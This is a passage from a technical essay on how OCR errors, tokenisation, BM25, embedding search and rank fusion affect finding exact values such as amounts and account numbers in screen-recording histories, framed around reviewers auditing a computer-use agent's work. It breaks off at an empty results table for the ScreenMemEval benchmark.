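Lee and colleagues also found that the altered words made models less reliable on the rest of the page. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.40% of words on clean pages, but 2.93% of the unaltered words on pages with scrambled ones. A screen full of reference codes might also make models misread the ordinary words around them more often, though Lee and colleagues did not test codes.

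In the closest experiment, Qwen3-VL-4B had to read a single highlighted word. It read 96.4% of normal words exactly, but only 76.2% of words with randomly replaced letters. It never turned a random string back into the original word, presumably because the string no longer resembled it. Most errors were off by a character or two, and in 4% of cases the answer was unrelated, often another prominent word from the same page. When someone searches for a booking reference, a wrong letter can make the search fail just as a rewritten word can.

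*When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) reports that large multimodal models have the same weakness with text in photographs, reading meaningful words accurately but failing when those words are replaced with meaningless strings.

A language model has little basis for choosing between 4,800 and 4,300, so it can't correct a misread digit, but it also does less harm to numbers than to near-words. A number's accuracy depends almost entirely on the image. Where exact codes and amounts matter, it makes sense to index the uncorrected text, perhaps alongside the corrected version. Ko and colleagues ran Apple's OCR with language correction on, which suits questions about what someone was doing better than questions about a particular code.

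### How accurate OCR is on screenshots

Researchers usually report OCR accuracy as a character error rate. They count the character insertions, replacements and deletions needed to turn the OCR output into the true text, then divide by the number of characters in the true text. Reading 4,800 as 4,300 is one replacement in five characters, or 20%. The word error rate counts whole words instead, so the same mistake gives an error rate of 100%.

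Chiatti, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Text Extraction and Retrieval from Smartphone Screenshots*, ran an early test on real screen histories. Their study collected over a million images from 54 people, with a screenshot every five seconds. Three annotators transcribed 1,360 smartphone screenshots by hand for comparison. The team converted the images to black and white, cut out the regions with text, and ran Tesseract 4 on them. It got 74.8% of the characters and 66.2% of the words right, or 71.2% of the words if word order was ignored.

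The transcribers also made mistakes, which accounted for about six percentage points of the apparent OCR error. Before the team corrected them, character accuracy appeared to be only 68.9%. Most of the remaining problems came from icons, unusual fonts, text close in colour to its background, and overlapping regions that the software read twice. Chiatti and colleagues expected laptop screens to be harder to read because several windows can be visible at once, each with its own colours.

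OCR has improved since 2018, but engines still differ widely. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared three open-source engines on images from a large web dataset, many of them screenshots or product pictures. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026) tested newer versions of the same engines on receipts and forms. Both measured the share of words that each engine recovered, ignoring word order.

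| Images | Tesseract | EasyOCR | PaddleOCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web images, often screenshots or products | 18% | 47% | 68% |
| Receipts (CORD) | 47% | 51% | 80% |
| Forms (DeepForm) | 67% | 86% | 96% |
| Forms (FUNSD) | 59% | 43% | 75% |

Tesseract's 18% looks impossible beside its results in the study by Lee and colleagues, where it misread only 0.4% of the words on clean pages. The letters themselves were probably no harder. The clean pages had a single column of black text on white, while web images have coloured backgrounds, pictures and text of many sizes. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in finding and separating the text. On a desktop, OCR software will probably read the body of a document almost perfectly and do much worse on toolbars, dense tables and pale grey labels. (The choice of engine matters less for finding a half-remembered task, where Ko and colleagues saw scores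 change by at most 1.6 points.)

Zhang and colleagues are among the few who report a separate result for screens. The largest PP-OCRv6 model scored 82.5%, against 73.8% for Qwen3-VL-235B, 73.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 67.7% for GPT-5.5. On characters that are easy to confuse, it scored 64.9%, and none of the vision-language models scored above 56.1%. Baidu ran these tests on its own images, and the paper doesn't define "screen displays", which may include photographs of instrument panels. Newer vision-language models have come out since. The scores are useful mainly as a warning that even a model built to read text often misreads easily confused characters.

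On the same paper's test designed to provoke invented text, the largest PP-OCRv6 model gave correct output for 93.2% of the samples, compared with 72.6% to 85.0% for the vision-language models. The paper describes an absence of invented text as a critical advantage of specialised OCR, but this model still failed on nearly 7% of the samples.

None of these tests measures how often an engine reads an entire number correctly on an ordinary desktop screen, which is the figure a reviewer would most want. Anyone who plans to rely on a screen history for numbers could measure this fairly easily by displaying a few hundred known amounts and account numbers in the relevant applications and running the recorder's own OCR on them.

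### Errors that repeat

An amount often stays on screen for half a minute, so a recorder may take six snapshots of it. The OCR readings of these snapshots aren't independent, so the chance of misreading the amount all six times is higher than it would be if they were. If OCR misread 30% of items and the readings were independent, that chance would be 0.3⁶, or less than 0.1%.

Xu and Wang compared the output of Qwen3-VL-4B with the true text of about 2,000 screenshots. They counted an item as misread if the model missed it or got its text or state wrong. Of the items the model misread in one session, it misread 73.2% again in another, compared with the 30.9% expected if errors were independent and occurred at the same overall rate. When the model got a piece of text wrong twice, it wrote the same wrong text 98.9% of the time. Most of the errors were omissions, so many items never appeared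 in the extracted text.

This test somewhat exaggerates the problem. The simulated apps draw a repeated screen identically every time. Xu and Wang also chose a weak setup, a small model reading half-size screenshots of Chinese-language apps, so that there would be errors to study. But a real desktop is also largely identical from one snapshot to the next, and the same OCR software will normally make the same mistake on the same pixels.

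Heidarysafa and colleagues suggested using neighbouring frames to correct a wrong address. That can work when video noise caused the error, because the noise varies from frame to frame. It won't help when the OCR software consistently mistakes a particular font's 8 for a 3. A second OCR engine is more likely to catch such an error than a second snapshot, provided it doesn't make the same mistake.

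### An attempt to convert whole recordings

Recchia and colleagues tried to go beyond indexing words by producing a written account of each recording that would be suitable for training a language model. The account would include the pages a participant visited, the text on them and what the participant did.

Their first system used the change detector, Tesseract to read the text and web addresses, and GPT-4 to describe what the user had done between two frames. It got 61%, 77% and 14% of the web addresses right in the three test recordings. It then joined overlapping pieces of text from the same address. In two recordings, 76% to 85% of the joined text was right, but in the third this step failed completely, mainly because the addresses were wrong. GPT-4's descriptions were accurate 17% to 46% of the time. It had trouble with typing and new tabs, and with distinguishing the user's actions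 from animations and automatic page refreshes.

For the whole system, only 19% to 37% of the output was correct, and it covered 24% to 30% of what the human annotators had recorded. Each stage depended on the one before, so errors accumulated. Heidarysafa and colleagues, who also used Tesseract on address bars, reported correct results "with very few exceptions" but gave no figure. They needed only the domain, such as americanthinker.com, which is short and often made of ordinary words, so it is much easier to read than a full address with a long string of parameters.

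In the second, simpler system, GPT-4o-mini transcribed each frame that the hash comparison had kept, and the program distinguished only between going to a page and reading it. Recchia and colleagues found the text recognition dramatically better, but they had changed their goals so much that their annotated recordings no longer suited them, and they did no formal evaluation. The improvement is believable because Tesseract does poorly on web images.

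Their published sample also shows a transcription error that remained. One participant was researching Lojban, an invented language whose words look meaningless to most readers. In two transcripts of the same results page, GPT-4o-mini spelled the name of a Lojban dictionary correctly once, as "jbovlaste", and incorrectly once, as "jbovalte". A search for the correct name would find only one of the transcripts.

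### Accessibility text as an alternative

Accessibility text avoids these misreadings, whatever the font or resolution. A program that collects this text whenever the application reports a change, as DejaView did, can also record a notice that appears and disappears between two snapshots, in which case the index contains words with no corresponding image.

The experiments by Xu and Wang give some idea of how much exact text can help. Agents that had learned from text completed 87.5% of tasks when they received the true text of each screen, but 43.0% when the small vision-language model had to read the screenshots. The true text came from the rendered page and was similar to good accessibility text. One would expect a smaller gain from better OCR, for the reasons already given and because completing a task is harder than finding a word.

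Training the vision-language model on about 2,000 screenshots paired with their true text closed most of the gap, raising success to 80.9%. An organisation whose agents always use the same few applications could do something similar, using accessibility text as the true text. The benefit may not carry over to other applications. On apps left out of the training, the model misread less, but task success didn't measurably improve.

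Accessibility text also has gaps. A scanned invoice is an image, so its contents don't appear unless someone has added a description. A remote desktop program typically receives only a picture of the other computer's screen. Some applications draw their own buttons and tables without reporting their contents to the operating system. OCR can still read the text in all three cases.

Applications can also cause the opposite problem by supplying text that never appeared on screen, such as the rest of a web page when only the top is visible, the contents of a closed menu, or labels meant only for screen readers. Xu and Wang had to build their text lists to exclude hidden content, and they checked the lists for any that got through. A reviewer searching an unfiltered index might find an account number listed at a time when the agent had the page open, even though the number was three screens down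 and the agent never scrolled to it.

That counts as a false result if the agent works from screenshots, because it can't have seen the number. But some agents receive the page's underlying text directly, so the hidden number was part of their input even though no snapshot shows it.

Because OCR and accessibility text have very different weaknesses, it makes sense to collect both and record which source each word came from. If both contain 4,800 at the same position, the amount was almost certainly on screen. If OCR has 4,300 where the accessibility text has 4,800, the accessibility text is probably right, although on a fast-changing screen the program may have collected the two at slightly different moments. If only the accessibility text contains the amount, it may have been out of view, so the reviewer should check the snapshot.

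## Building a text index that can find an exact value

A search for an amount can fail even when OCR has read every character correctly. The index stores the amount in pieces, and a query typed in a slightly different format breaks into different pieces. A recorder can largely prevent these misses by storing values in a standard form. Misses caused by misread characters are harder to prevent.

### How an inverted index works

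Most text search programs use an inverted index, a table from each token to the places where it occurs. A token is usually a word or a run of digits. Suppose a screen history has three snapshots. The first contains only the words "Invoice from Hartwell", the second "Pay Hartwell 4800" and the third "Invoice paid". The index then looks like this:

| Token | Snapshots, with the token's position |
|---|---|
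| 4800 | 2 (third) |
| from | 1 (second) |
| hartwell | 1 (third), 2 (second) |
| invoice | 1 (first), 3 (first) |
| paid | 3 (second) |
| pay | 2 (first) |

When a user searches for "Hartwell" and "4800", the program fetches the list of snapshots for each token and keeps only those on both lists, which here is just snapshot 2. It can also search for the exact phrase "Hartwell 4800", because the positions show that the two tokens were side by side. A search for "pay" won't return snapshot 3, since "paid" is a different token.

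With an index, the program doesn't have to read through the stored text during a search. In an example from SQLite, counting the emails that contain "linux" in a collection of 517,430 took about 0.03 seconds with an index and 22.5 seconds without one. A recorder that takes a snapshot every five seconds would need about 90 eight-hour days to collect that many snapshots.

### Ranking results with BM25

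If a search returns many snapshots, the program has to put them in some order. BM25, the standard formula for this, gives each snapshot a score for every word in the query and adds the scores up. The score for one word is

IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/A))

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the snapshot, L is the snapshot's length in tokens, and A is the average length. IDF measures how rare the word is. If n of N snapshots contain it, IDF = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)). FTS5, the full-text search extension of SQLite, fixes k₁ at 1.2 and b at 0.75.

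In a history of 1,000 snapshots where 200 contain "invoice" and 3 contain "Hartwell", the IDF is 1.38 for "invoice" and 5.65 for "Hartwell". If a snapshot of average length contains a word once, the rest of the formula comes to 1, so these are also the scores. Each further occurrence adds less. Three occurrences multiply the score by 1.57, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.2. A screen full of the word "invoice" therefore scores at most 3.05, well below an average-length screen that mentions "Hartwell" once. Longer screens score lower, so a single occurrence on a screen with twice the average amount of text scores 29% lower than on an average one.

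BM25 is little help to a reviewer who searches for a single amount. The IDF is the same for every result, so the order depends only on how often the amount occurs and how much other text is on the screen. A half-empty confirmation page will rank above a crowded ledger, even if she needs the ledger. It would probably be better to sort the results by time and group consecutive snapshots of the same screen.

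Grouping also keeps the IDF of rare words high. Without it, if a Hartwell invoice stays open for an hour and the recorder indexes a snapshot every five seconds, the name goes into the index 720 times, and its IDF drops to that of a common word.

### How the splitting rule decides what a search can find

To index text, a program first has to split it into tokens. By default, FTS5 treats letters and digits as parts of tokens and every other character as a separator. This works well for prose but badly for values. *SQLite FTS5 Tokenizers unicode61 and ascii* (Feldroy, 2025) shows that the default rule splits the version number "v1.2" into "v1" and "2".

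An amount of "$1,249.00" becomes three tokens: 1, 249 and 00. FTS5 splits the query by the same rule and looks for the resulting tokens next to each other and in the same order. What the reviewer gets therefore depends on how she types the amount:

- **1249** is a single token that isn't in the index, so she gets nothing.
- **249.00** becomes 249 and 00. It finds $1,249.00, but also $5,249.00 and every other amount that ends the same way.
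- **1,249** becomes 1 and 249. It finds $1,249.00, but also $1,249,000.
- **1,249.00** finds the amount. It also finds 1.249,00, the way a German website would write it, because the separators don't matter.

The rule also discards currency symbols and minus signs, so a search for a payment of $1,249.00 also returns a refund of −€1,249.00.

The main danger with email addresses is a false match. FTS5 splits j.smith@hartwell.com into j, smith, hartwell and com, so a search for the full address also returns a.j.smith@hartwell.com, which may belong to someone else, and j.smith@hartwell-com.net, the kind of address a fraudster might register to divert a payment. A reviewer who saw only that the search had found a match could wrongly conclude that the agent had written to the right person. FTS5 also ignores case and, by default, removes accents. This lets a search for "Jose" find "José", but it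 also means that an imitation address that differs from the real one only by an accent will match.

Searches for bank account numbers fail because of spaces. A British IBAN, the international form of an account number, has 22 characters, and websites usually show it in groups of four, as in GB29 NWBK 6016 1331 9268 19. FTS5 splits this into six tokens. If the reviewer pastes the number without spaces, her query is a single token and finds nothing. Searching for the last four characters, 6819, also fails because the grouping splits them across two tokens. Even if the screen showed the number without spaces, FTS5 could match only the beginning of a token (with a query such as GB29\*), not its end.

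A typed amount such as 249.00 usually becomes several tokens, so searching for it depends on the stored positions, which take a lot of space. In a test with SQLite, the index for 1,636 MiB of email took 743 MiB with positions but only 134 MiB when it recorded only which email contained each token. According to SQLite's *Documentation Source Text*, FTS5 can't run phrase searches on the smaller index. A program could instead look for 249 and 00 anywhere on the same screen, but "00" appears on almost any screen with prices, so the program would in effect be searching for 249 alone.

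The program should also put double quotation marks around whatever the user types. Without them, FTS5 treats some punctuation as commands, and a search for a hyphenated reference such as INV-2041 can cause an error. If the program responds by displaying "no results", the reviewer can't tell whether the search failed or the reference is absent.

A developer can change the splitting rule so that commas, full stops and @ signs count as part of a token. This keeps "1,249.00" and "j.smith@hartwell.com" whole, which would fix many searches for values. But it would also break many ordinary searches, because punctuation at the end of a word or number stays attached. "Hartwell," becomes a different token from "Hartwell", and "1,249.00." at the end of a sentence becomes a different token from "1,249.00".

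### Indexing every run of three characters

FTS5 can also index trigrams, which are overlapping runs of three characters. It splits "1,249" into "1,2", ",24" and "249". A query of three or more characters then matches anywhere it appears in the text, even in the middle of a word.

A trigram index finds 6819 at the end of an account number written without spaces. It also keeps punctuation, so a search for j.smith@hartwell.com no longer returns the address at hartwell-com.net. The search still returns a.j.smith@hartwell.com, which contains the whole query.

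Substring search only partly solves the problem of finding amounts. A search for "1249" still misses "1,249" because the comma separates the digits. A search for a short number like 480 returns too many results, including 4800, 14805 and any phone number with those digits in a row, and 48 is too short to search for at all. Wildcards help a little. In SQLite, the underscore in `1_249` matches any one character, so the pattern finds both 1,249 and 1.249, but it also finds 10249.

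### Storing values in a standard form

A better solution is for the program to recognise values as it builds the index and store each one in a separate field, in one standard form. The program searches the text of each snapshot for patterns that look like amounts, dates, addresses or account numbers. It converts "$1,249.00", "USD 1249" and "1.249,00 $" to the same value, 1249.00 US dollars. It writes dates as year, month and day, puts email addresses in lower case and removes the spaces from account numbers. When a reviewer types a value, the program converts it in the same way before searching, so she can use any format.

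FTS5 allows several named columns in one index and can restrict a search to one of them. The default splitting rule still applies within each column, so an amount stored as "1249.00" would split again. Storing it as a whole number of cents, 124900, avoids this. An ordinary database table may be more useful because it compares whole values and can search a range, such as amounts between 4,000 and 5,000. This would help a reviewer who knows that a payment was about 4,800 but not whether it included a fee.

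The table compares the three approaches on the examples above. A search can fail by missing a value that was on screen or by returning one that the reviewer didn't ask for.

| On screen | Search | Default tokens | Trigrams | Value field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,249.00 | 1249 | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| $5,249.00 | 249.00 | Wrongly returns it | Wrongly returns it | Leaves it out |
| $1,249,000 | 1,249 | Wrongly returns it | Wrongly returns it | Leaves it out |
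| j.smith@hartwell-com.net | j.smith@hartwell.com | Wrongly returns it | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
| a.j.smith@hartwell.com | j.smith@hartwell.com | Wrongly returns it | Wrongly returns it | Leaves it out |
| GB29 NWBK 6016 1331 9268 19 | The same number without spaces | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |

Conversion requires some guesses. "1.249" means 1,249 in Germany and a little over one in the United States, and 03/04/2026 is in March or April depending on the country. It is safest to store both readings and mark them as uncertain. A rounded figure such as "4.8k" could be anything from about 4,750 to 4,850, so it makes sense to store it as a range. If the currency appears only in a column heading, the currency field should stay blank rather than default to dollars.

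The program should keep the original text beside each converted value, along with its position on the screen. The reviewer can then see why a result matched, and the developer can improve the conversion rules later and rerun them on the old text. FTS5 can save space by storing only the index and not the text, but changing the rules would then mean running OCR again on every image, if the images still existed.

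Even a correct value can mislead when it loses its formatting. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract in which someone had crossed out a daily penalty of $5,000 and replaced it with $2,000. The OCR output read "$5,000 $2,000 per day", with every character correct. An index built from that text would return the contract for either amount, and only the image shows that the $5,000 penalty no longer applies. Shopping sites create the same problem when they show an old price with a line through it.

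### What OCR errors cost

If OCR misreads each character with probability e, and the errors are independent, it reads a string of n characters correctly with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. It is therefore less likely to read a British IBAN correctly, which has 22 characters, than the amount "1,249.00", which has 8.

| Character error rate | 8 characters all correct | 22 characters all correct |
|---|---|---|
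| 0.1% | 99% | 98% |
| 1% | 92% | 80% |
| 5% | 66% | 32% |
| 20% | 17% | 0.7% |

If OCR misread 1% of characters, which would be an excellent rate for most purposes, an exact search would miss one account number in five. Finding 99% of them would require fewer than one OCR error in about 2,200 characters.

OCR errors tend to cluster, which affects how many values an exact search finds. Suppose OCR reads 90% of a screen perfectly and gets 10% of the characters wrong in the rest, such as a panel of small grey text. The average error rate is still 1%. If account numbers are spread evenly over the screen, an exact search finds 91% of them, compared with 80% when the errors are spread evenly, but only 10% of those in the grey panel.

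Repeated snapshots of an unchanged screen help little, since OCR software tends to misread the same pixels in the same way. A search is more likely to find an account number that appears in different places, such as a payment form, a confirmation page and an email receipt, each with its own font and background. If each of those three readings had an independent 80% chance of being correct, the search would have a 99% chance of finding at least one but only a 51% chance of finding all three. A reviewer can probably use the results to jump to the payment, but the number of results isn't a reliable count of how many times the account number appeared.

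### Approximate matching

A program can tolerate OCR errors by accepting near matches. It usually measures closeness by edit distance, the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. "Hartwel1", which ends in the digit 1, is one edit from "Hartwell".

Approximate matching suits names, especially long ones, because few strings close to a real name are also names. If a search for "Hartwell" returns "Hartwel1" or "Hantwell", the result is almost certainly a misreading. Short names are riskier because "Lee" differs by only one letter from "Lea" and "Leo".

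Every near match for an amount is another possible amount. Replacing one digit of 4800 gives 35 other four-digit numbers. Deleting a zero gives 480, and adding one gives 48000. If a reviewer wants to know whether the agent paid 4800 or 4300, a search that treats the two as equivalent hides the difference.

Account numbers are long and mostly numeric, but many formats include check digits, which amounts lack. In an IBAN, these are the third and fourth characters, which the bank calculates from the rest of the number. Changing any single digit makes the check fail. A recorder can run this check on every IBAN it extracts and flag failures as probable misreadings. A near match that fails the check may well be the account the reviewer wants, but one that passes is probably a different account, and she should not accept it as the same one.

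Rules for particular confusions work better than a general tolerance for errors. OCR often mistakes 0 for O, 1 for l or I, 5 for S and 8 for B. A program that searches for 4800 can add variants such as 48OO and 4B00 to the query. These aren't valid amounts, so they are almost certainly misreadings, and including them produces almost no false results. For part numbers and booking references, which mix letters and digits, the program can store a second version of each code with every O changed to 0 and every l or I changed to 1, then make the same changes to the query. A search for "B0LT-5" will then find the code even if OCR read it as "BOLT-5". Two different codes will occasionally match, but the reviewer can tell them apart by looking at the images.

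Confusions between two digits, such as 3 and 8, have no such safe rule. The program could show possible misreadings in a separate list, each with a small piece of the original image. The reviewer could check a dozen in a few seconds, and the main list would contain only exact matches.

### Tests of search in misread text

*The TREC-5 Confusion Track* (Kantor and Voorhees, 2000) reports the classic experiment on how misread characters affect search. TREC is a series of comparisons of search systems organised by NIST, the US standards institute. The organisers took 55,600 documents from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and made two damaged versions by running OCR on images of the pages. About 5% of the characters were wrong in one version and about 20% in the other, for which they had first reduced the resolution of the images.

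The participants had to find one particular document for each of 49 questions, such as a request for theft data on the Chevrolet Corsica. The organisers chose this task, known-item search, partly because OCR errors do the most harm to rare words, which people rely on to find a specific document. Searching a screen history for something seen before is a very similar task.

Four groups submitted results for the 20% version, and NIST published their methods in the conference proceedings. A group from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology did best. For each query word, its system looked for stretches of text with an edit distance of less than 20% of the word's length, and each one added to the document's score. Because this was slow, the system first used a quick trigram search to select 2,000 documents per question. A recorder could use the same two steps. The length rule also suits values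 quite well, because it allows one error in an eight-letter name but none in "4800".

George Mason University and CLARITECH, a search company, came next, with nearly equal results at first. George Mason compared overlapping runs of four characters. CLARITECH replaced each word that wasn't in its dictionary with the one that best fitted the sentence. After the groups had examined about 2,000 documents across all the questions, CLARITECH's results levelled off, while George Mason kept finding a few more documents. Rutgers University, which used simple wildcards, found about 20 of the 49 documents early on and then hardly any more.

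Kantor and Voorhees conclude that methods that estimated the original text generally did better than those that only added damaged forms to the query. The evidence is fairly thin, because there were few groups and their systems also differed in how they weighted words and document length. The Swiss group's initial trigram search was much more effective than George Mason's four-character search, and the organisers couldn't say how much of the difference came from the weighting.

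CLARITECH's approach is also less useful now, because it corrected only words missing from a dictionary. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) compared the errors of different kinds of OCR systems in 16 languages. EasyOCR might read "by" as "bv", which a dictionary check catches. Vision-language models more often produce another real word, such as "has" for "had". In the ten languages where Nguyen and Zang could count real-word errors, general vision-language models made them more often than random letter errors would in all but one comparison. A dictionary also doesn't help with misread numbers.

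*Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) tested search with 2,534 queries on imperfect transcriptions of Greek papyri made by handwriting recognition software. Ranking by edit distance found 92% of the relevant documents in the first 20 results when 5% of the characters were wrong, 68% at an error rate of 20% and 51% at 30%. BM25 found 29% at the highest error rate. The researchers had tuned BM25 on clean text, where indexing runs of six letters worked best, but a single wrong letter can corrupt six of those runs. A screen recorder's developer could make the same mistake by testing only on screens that were read without errors.

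Queries of 10 to 12 letters still worked with 20% errors, while those of three to six letters tolerated only 3%. Longer strings fare worse in the formula above because it applies to exact matching, where one error anywhere is enough to lose the string. With approximate matching, a long string usually has enough correct letters left to identify it, but a short string, as most amounts are, soon looks like something else.

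In the same study, exact matching missed more as errors increased, but 84% of its results were still correct at a 20% error rate. The paper calls missing matches the safer failure for a scholar who asks whether a phrase occurs at all. It is the more dangerous failure for a reviewer who wants to confirm that an agent never used an account, because a missed match can produce the empty result she hopes to see.

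Most newer studies test retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds passages and a language model answers a question from them. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced OHRBench, a test with 8,561 page images and 8,498 questions. Its retrieval score measures how much of the passage containing the answer appeared in the top two results. The score was 70.0 with perfect text and between 40.9 and 59.2 with OCR text, depending on the OCR system. For plain text, the best OCR system came within 6 points of the perfect version, but for tables the gap was almost 10 points. Amounts on a screen are often in tables. Newer OCR systems would probably lose less.

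The same experiments compared BM25 with embedding search at increasing levels of damage. Both got steadily worse, and most of the systems lost nearly half their performance when the damage was severe, so matching by meaning doesn't make up for text that OCR has misread.

Later studies disagree about how much retrieval would improve with better OCR. *Retrieval or Representation?* (2026) found that better OCR improved both BM25 and embedding search, and that missing or badly read text was a main cause of failure. *CMDR* (2026) found little difference between Tesseract and a much newer OCR model, and attributed most failures to questions that required context from other pages.

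The difference probably depends on how much surrounding text a search can use. Sun and colleagues found that on pages with watermarks, OCR scored only 80.5%, but a language model using that text answered 90.2% of the questions correctly, because the surrounding words made up for many of the errors. Someone who asks which invoice the agent disputed can likewise still find the answer despite a misread word or two. None of these studies tested searches for a lone account number, which has no surrounding words to make up for an error. If OCR misreads one digit, an exact search won't find the number.

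## Searching by meaning or by image, and how accurate each method is

A text index helps only if the user types words that were on the screen. People often remember what they were doing but not the wording, and then they need a search that compares meanings or images. In a large 2026 test, such searches found the right piece of work far more often than BM25 did. The test provides much less evidence about how well they find a particular account number.

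### How embedding search works

An embedding is often a list of about 2,000 numbers, and the query's list is the same length as each snapshot's. The program usually measures how similar a query and a snapshot are by multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the products. If each list had only two numbers and the query were (0.8, 0.6), a snapshot at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A snapshot at (1, 0) would score 0.8 and rank lower.

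An embedding model learns which things belong close together from examples. In training it gets a question, a snapshot that answers the question and several that don't. If s is the question's similarity to the right snapshot and s₁, s₂ and so on are its similarities to the wrong ones, training tries to minimise

−log( e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + …) )

where τ is a small constant that sets how much a difference in similarity counts. When the right snapshot is well ahead of the others, the fraction is close to 1 and the whole expression is close to 0.

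Accuracy depends heavily on the wrong examples used in training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PIXELRAG*, used this formula to train a model that searches images of web pages. When the wrong examples were pages that belonged to other questions, the accuracy of the final answers dropped from 72.5% to 71.0%. Accuracy rose to 77.0% when they instead chose pages that closely resembled the right one and had a language model check that none of them also answered the question.

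This probably explains why embeddings are poor at telling amounts apart. A model that wasn't trained to separate payment forms that differ only in the amount is likely to give them similar embeddings. A developer could add such pairs to the training data, but a model trained on ordinary questions and pages will have seen few of them.

A recorder can compute the embedding from the OCR text or directly from the image. A text embedding can match different wording, so a search for "places to stay" can find a page of hotels. But it also reflects every OCR error and the jumbled text of overlapping windows, and it leaves out pictures, colours and layout.

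An embedding of the image keeps the layout and the pictures, and OCR errors can't affect it. It tends to lose small detail because a single list of numbers has to represent the whole screen, and one amount in a crowded table will barely change that list. Some models avoid this by storing a separate list for each small patch of the image. Wang and colleagues calculated that this would take about 875 lists of 128 numbers for an image of 875 × 1024 pixels. At two bytes per number, the 2.1 million snapshots of a year's screen history would need about 470 GB, even if each snapshot had only those dimensions.

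Embedding search also never returns an empty result. Every snapshot has some similarity to every query, so the program can always show the ten closest, even if the agent never saw the account number being searched for. A developer can set a minimum similarity, but a screen showing a different account number in the same form may well exceed it.

Search by meaning also doesn't distinguish the current screen from a similar, outdated one. *MemEye*, a test of visual memory in AI agents, found that search by meaning ranked outdated evidence above valid updates in over 76% of cases in one of the test's categories. If an agent typed 4,800 and then corrected it to 4,300, a search for the payment could easily put the uncorrected form first. Sorting the closest results by time would at least show the reviewer both versions.

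### Merging two rankings

A recorder with both a text index and an embedding index gets two rankings for each query. It can't simply add the scores, since BM25 scores have no upper limit while similarities usually lie between −1 and 1. Reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Buettcher described in 2009, ignores the scores and uses only the ranks. Each snapshot gets 1/(k + rank) from each list, and the program adds the two. The constant k controls how much the top few places count. With k = 10, three snapshots might come out like this:

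| Snapshot | Rank by text | Rank by embedding | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 | 1/11 + 1/40 = 0.116 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1/13 + 1/14 = 0.148 |
| C | 200 | 1 | 1/210 + 1/11 = 0.096 |

B ranks first although it was at the top of neither list. Someone with a vague memory usually wants this result, because two weak signs that agree are often better than one strong sign.

Merging the two rankings can hide an exact match. Suppose a reviewer searches for "invoice 4800", and A is the only snapshot that contains the amount. If the embedding index ranks A 1,000th, its combined score is 0.092. Any snapshot that ranks eleventh or better in both lists scores at least 2/21, or 0.095. Ten screens that show other invoices could therefore push A into eleventh place, off a page of ten results. A program meant for checking values should list exact matches separately, before merging the rankings.

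### Finding documents by how the screen looked

People can also search by appearance without an index, by looking through past screens. Hu and Lee tested this in 2020 with ScreenTrack, a Mac program that takes screenshots at regular intervals and plays them back as a time-lapse video. It has no search box, so the user drags a slider until she recognises a screen, then presses a button to reopen the web page or document.

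In Hu and Lee's first study, 20 university students shopped online for furniture for two rooms, with up to 25 minutes for each room. ScreenTrack took a screenshot every five seconds during one session and did not record the other. The researchers then asked the students to describe their favourite product of each type and reopen its page. For products from the unrecorded session, the students could use the browser history, a keyword search or any other ordinary method. Each room had three products, so there were 60 timed attempts with ScreenTrack and 60 without it.

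The students took an average of 27.1 seconds with ScreenTrack (standard deviation 26.3) and 42.9 seconds without it (standard deviation 30.8). Individual times varied widely, but the difference was statistically significant. The students also got faster from the first product to the third. Hu and Lee suggest this was because more of them used the slider instead of replaying the video from the start, and because they passed the other products while looking for one and remembered where those were.

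The second study was closer to office work. Eight people each started two slide presentations, one about Hawaii and one about Los Angeles, stopped after 15 minutes, and came back at least 48 hours later to finish. For the recorded presentation, they opened ScreenTrack about four times on average and spent 84 seconds in it. All but one used it to review what they had been doing. They generally made their first edit sooner than with the unrecorded presentation, though eight people are too few to measure the time saved. One participant had been interrupted while typing a search for family-friendly restaurants in Honolulu. The screenshot showed her half-finished search, but the slide had only a heading about places to eat.

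Conditions in both studies favoured visual search. A 25-minute session at one screenshot every five seconds produces only 300 images, and furniture pages are easy to tell apart. Hu and Lee expect the method to work less well for text documents that look alike, and to become very slow when the user doesn't know the date. Someone reviewing an agent's work never saw the screens, so she has nothing to recognise. The slider is more useful to her once a search has brought her close to the right moment.

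### How ScreenMemEval tests search

The most detailed test of search over screen histories is ScreenMemEval, which has 10,426 questions about three histories totaling 184 hours of recordings. Ko and colleagues built it to evaluate StreamEmbed, their own system for embedding screenshots. Two of the histories come from a public dataset of recordings by workers who agreed to record themselves doing computer tasks. The third shows a computer-use agent working for a fictional person.

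| | First worker | Second worker | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | 63,500 | 12,800 | 55,900 |
| Hours of recording | 88 | 18 | 78 |
| Average snapshots per task recording | 30 | 13 | 71 |
| Questions | 5,111 | 3,507 | 1,808 |

Each history consists of separate recordings of single tasks, which last about one to six minutes on average. The first worker's 88 hours are spread over 117 days, an average of 45 minutes a day. A recorder that ran all day would store that many snapshots in about 11 days, so a real user would search through far more material, much of it irrelevant.

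A language model wrote the questions from descriptions of the tasks (the instruction, application, time and steps), not from the screen text. Most questions concern one recording, for example which website the person used to look up hotels in Vienna, when she checked an airline's rules for bicycles, or what return date she set for a flight. Others need several recordings, for example how many times she searched on Airbnb in September or which of two tasks took longer.

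Ko and colleagues had a model compare each question with up to 30 similar recordings from the same history, because vague questions could have several right answers. If another recording supported a different answer, they discarded the question. If it supported the same answer, they counted that recording as relevant too. They kept a question comparing two recordings only if a language model could answer it with both but failed when either was missing. For counting questions, two independent recounts had to give exactly the same number.

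The main measure is Recall@10. For a question about one task, the search succeeds if any of the first ten snapshots comes from a relevant recording. For a question that needs three recordings, finding two of them scores two thirds.

### The results

The table shows the main methods' Recall@10, in percent, and their average time to index one snapshot from the first worker's history on an M2 Pro's GPU.

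| Method | First worker | Second worker | Agent | Seconds per snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
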